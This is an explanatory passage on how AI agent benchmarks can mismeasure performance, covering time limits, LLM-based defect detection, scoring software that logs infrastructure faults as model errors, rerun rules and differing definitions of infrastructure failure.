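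Time limits can make one agent program look much better than another, even when both use the same model. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a 20-point gap between programs that used GPT-5.4 and a 30-point gap between programs that used GPT-5.4 mini. The slower programs had often run out of time. A longer limit closed the first gap and cut the second to 5 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 later set an eight-hour limit for every task so that the strongest models rarely reach it.

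Language models can help find faulty tasks, but they often name the wrong fault. In *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, an agent built on GPT-5.4 identified the correct defect in 35% to 60% of tasks that benchmark authors had admitted were faulty. Counting every task an agent flagged, whatever reason it gave, overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points.

Scoring software can also record an infrastructure fault as a model's choice. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a test in which models manage a supply chain, the software treated a failed call to a model as an order for zero units and logged it as a rule violation. One model's calls failed because they exceeded a limit of 20 requests per minute, and slowing the requests fixed the problem. Slower requests would not have fixed DeepSeek's last seven failures, in which the model spent its whole allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning without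 writing an answer.

An agent can also be marked down for correctly reporting a tool failure. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), a robot's vision service went offline and the agent said so, but the scoring system graded this as a failure. The researchers later excluded and reran every affected attempt.

Reruns have to follow a fixed rule, because rerunning only an agent's own failures raises its score. An agent that succeeds half the time would succeed 75% of the time with one extra attempt after each failure. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) therefore allows reruns only after an infrastructure failure and reports the results with and without them.

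The rule also has to define an infrastructure failure, and benchmarks define it differently. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) checks first for infrastructure faults, including a timeout of the agent's isolated environment, then for rules that the agent's builder left out, and last for mistakes by the agent. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) counts timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures. Its main comparison has 768 scored runs, and it separately lists 215 runs that ended in API failures and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled.
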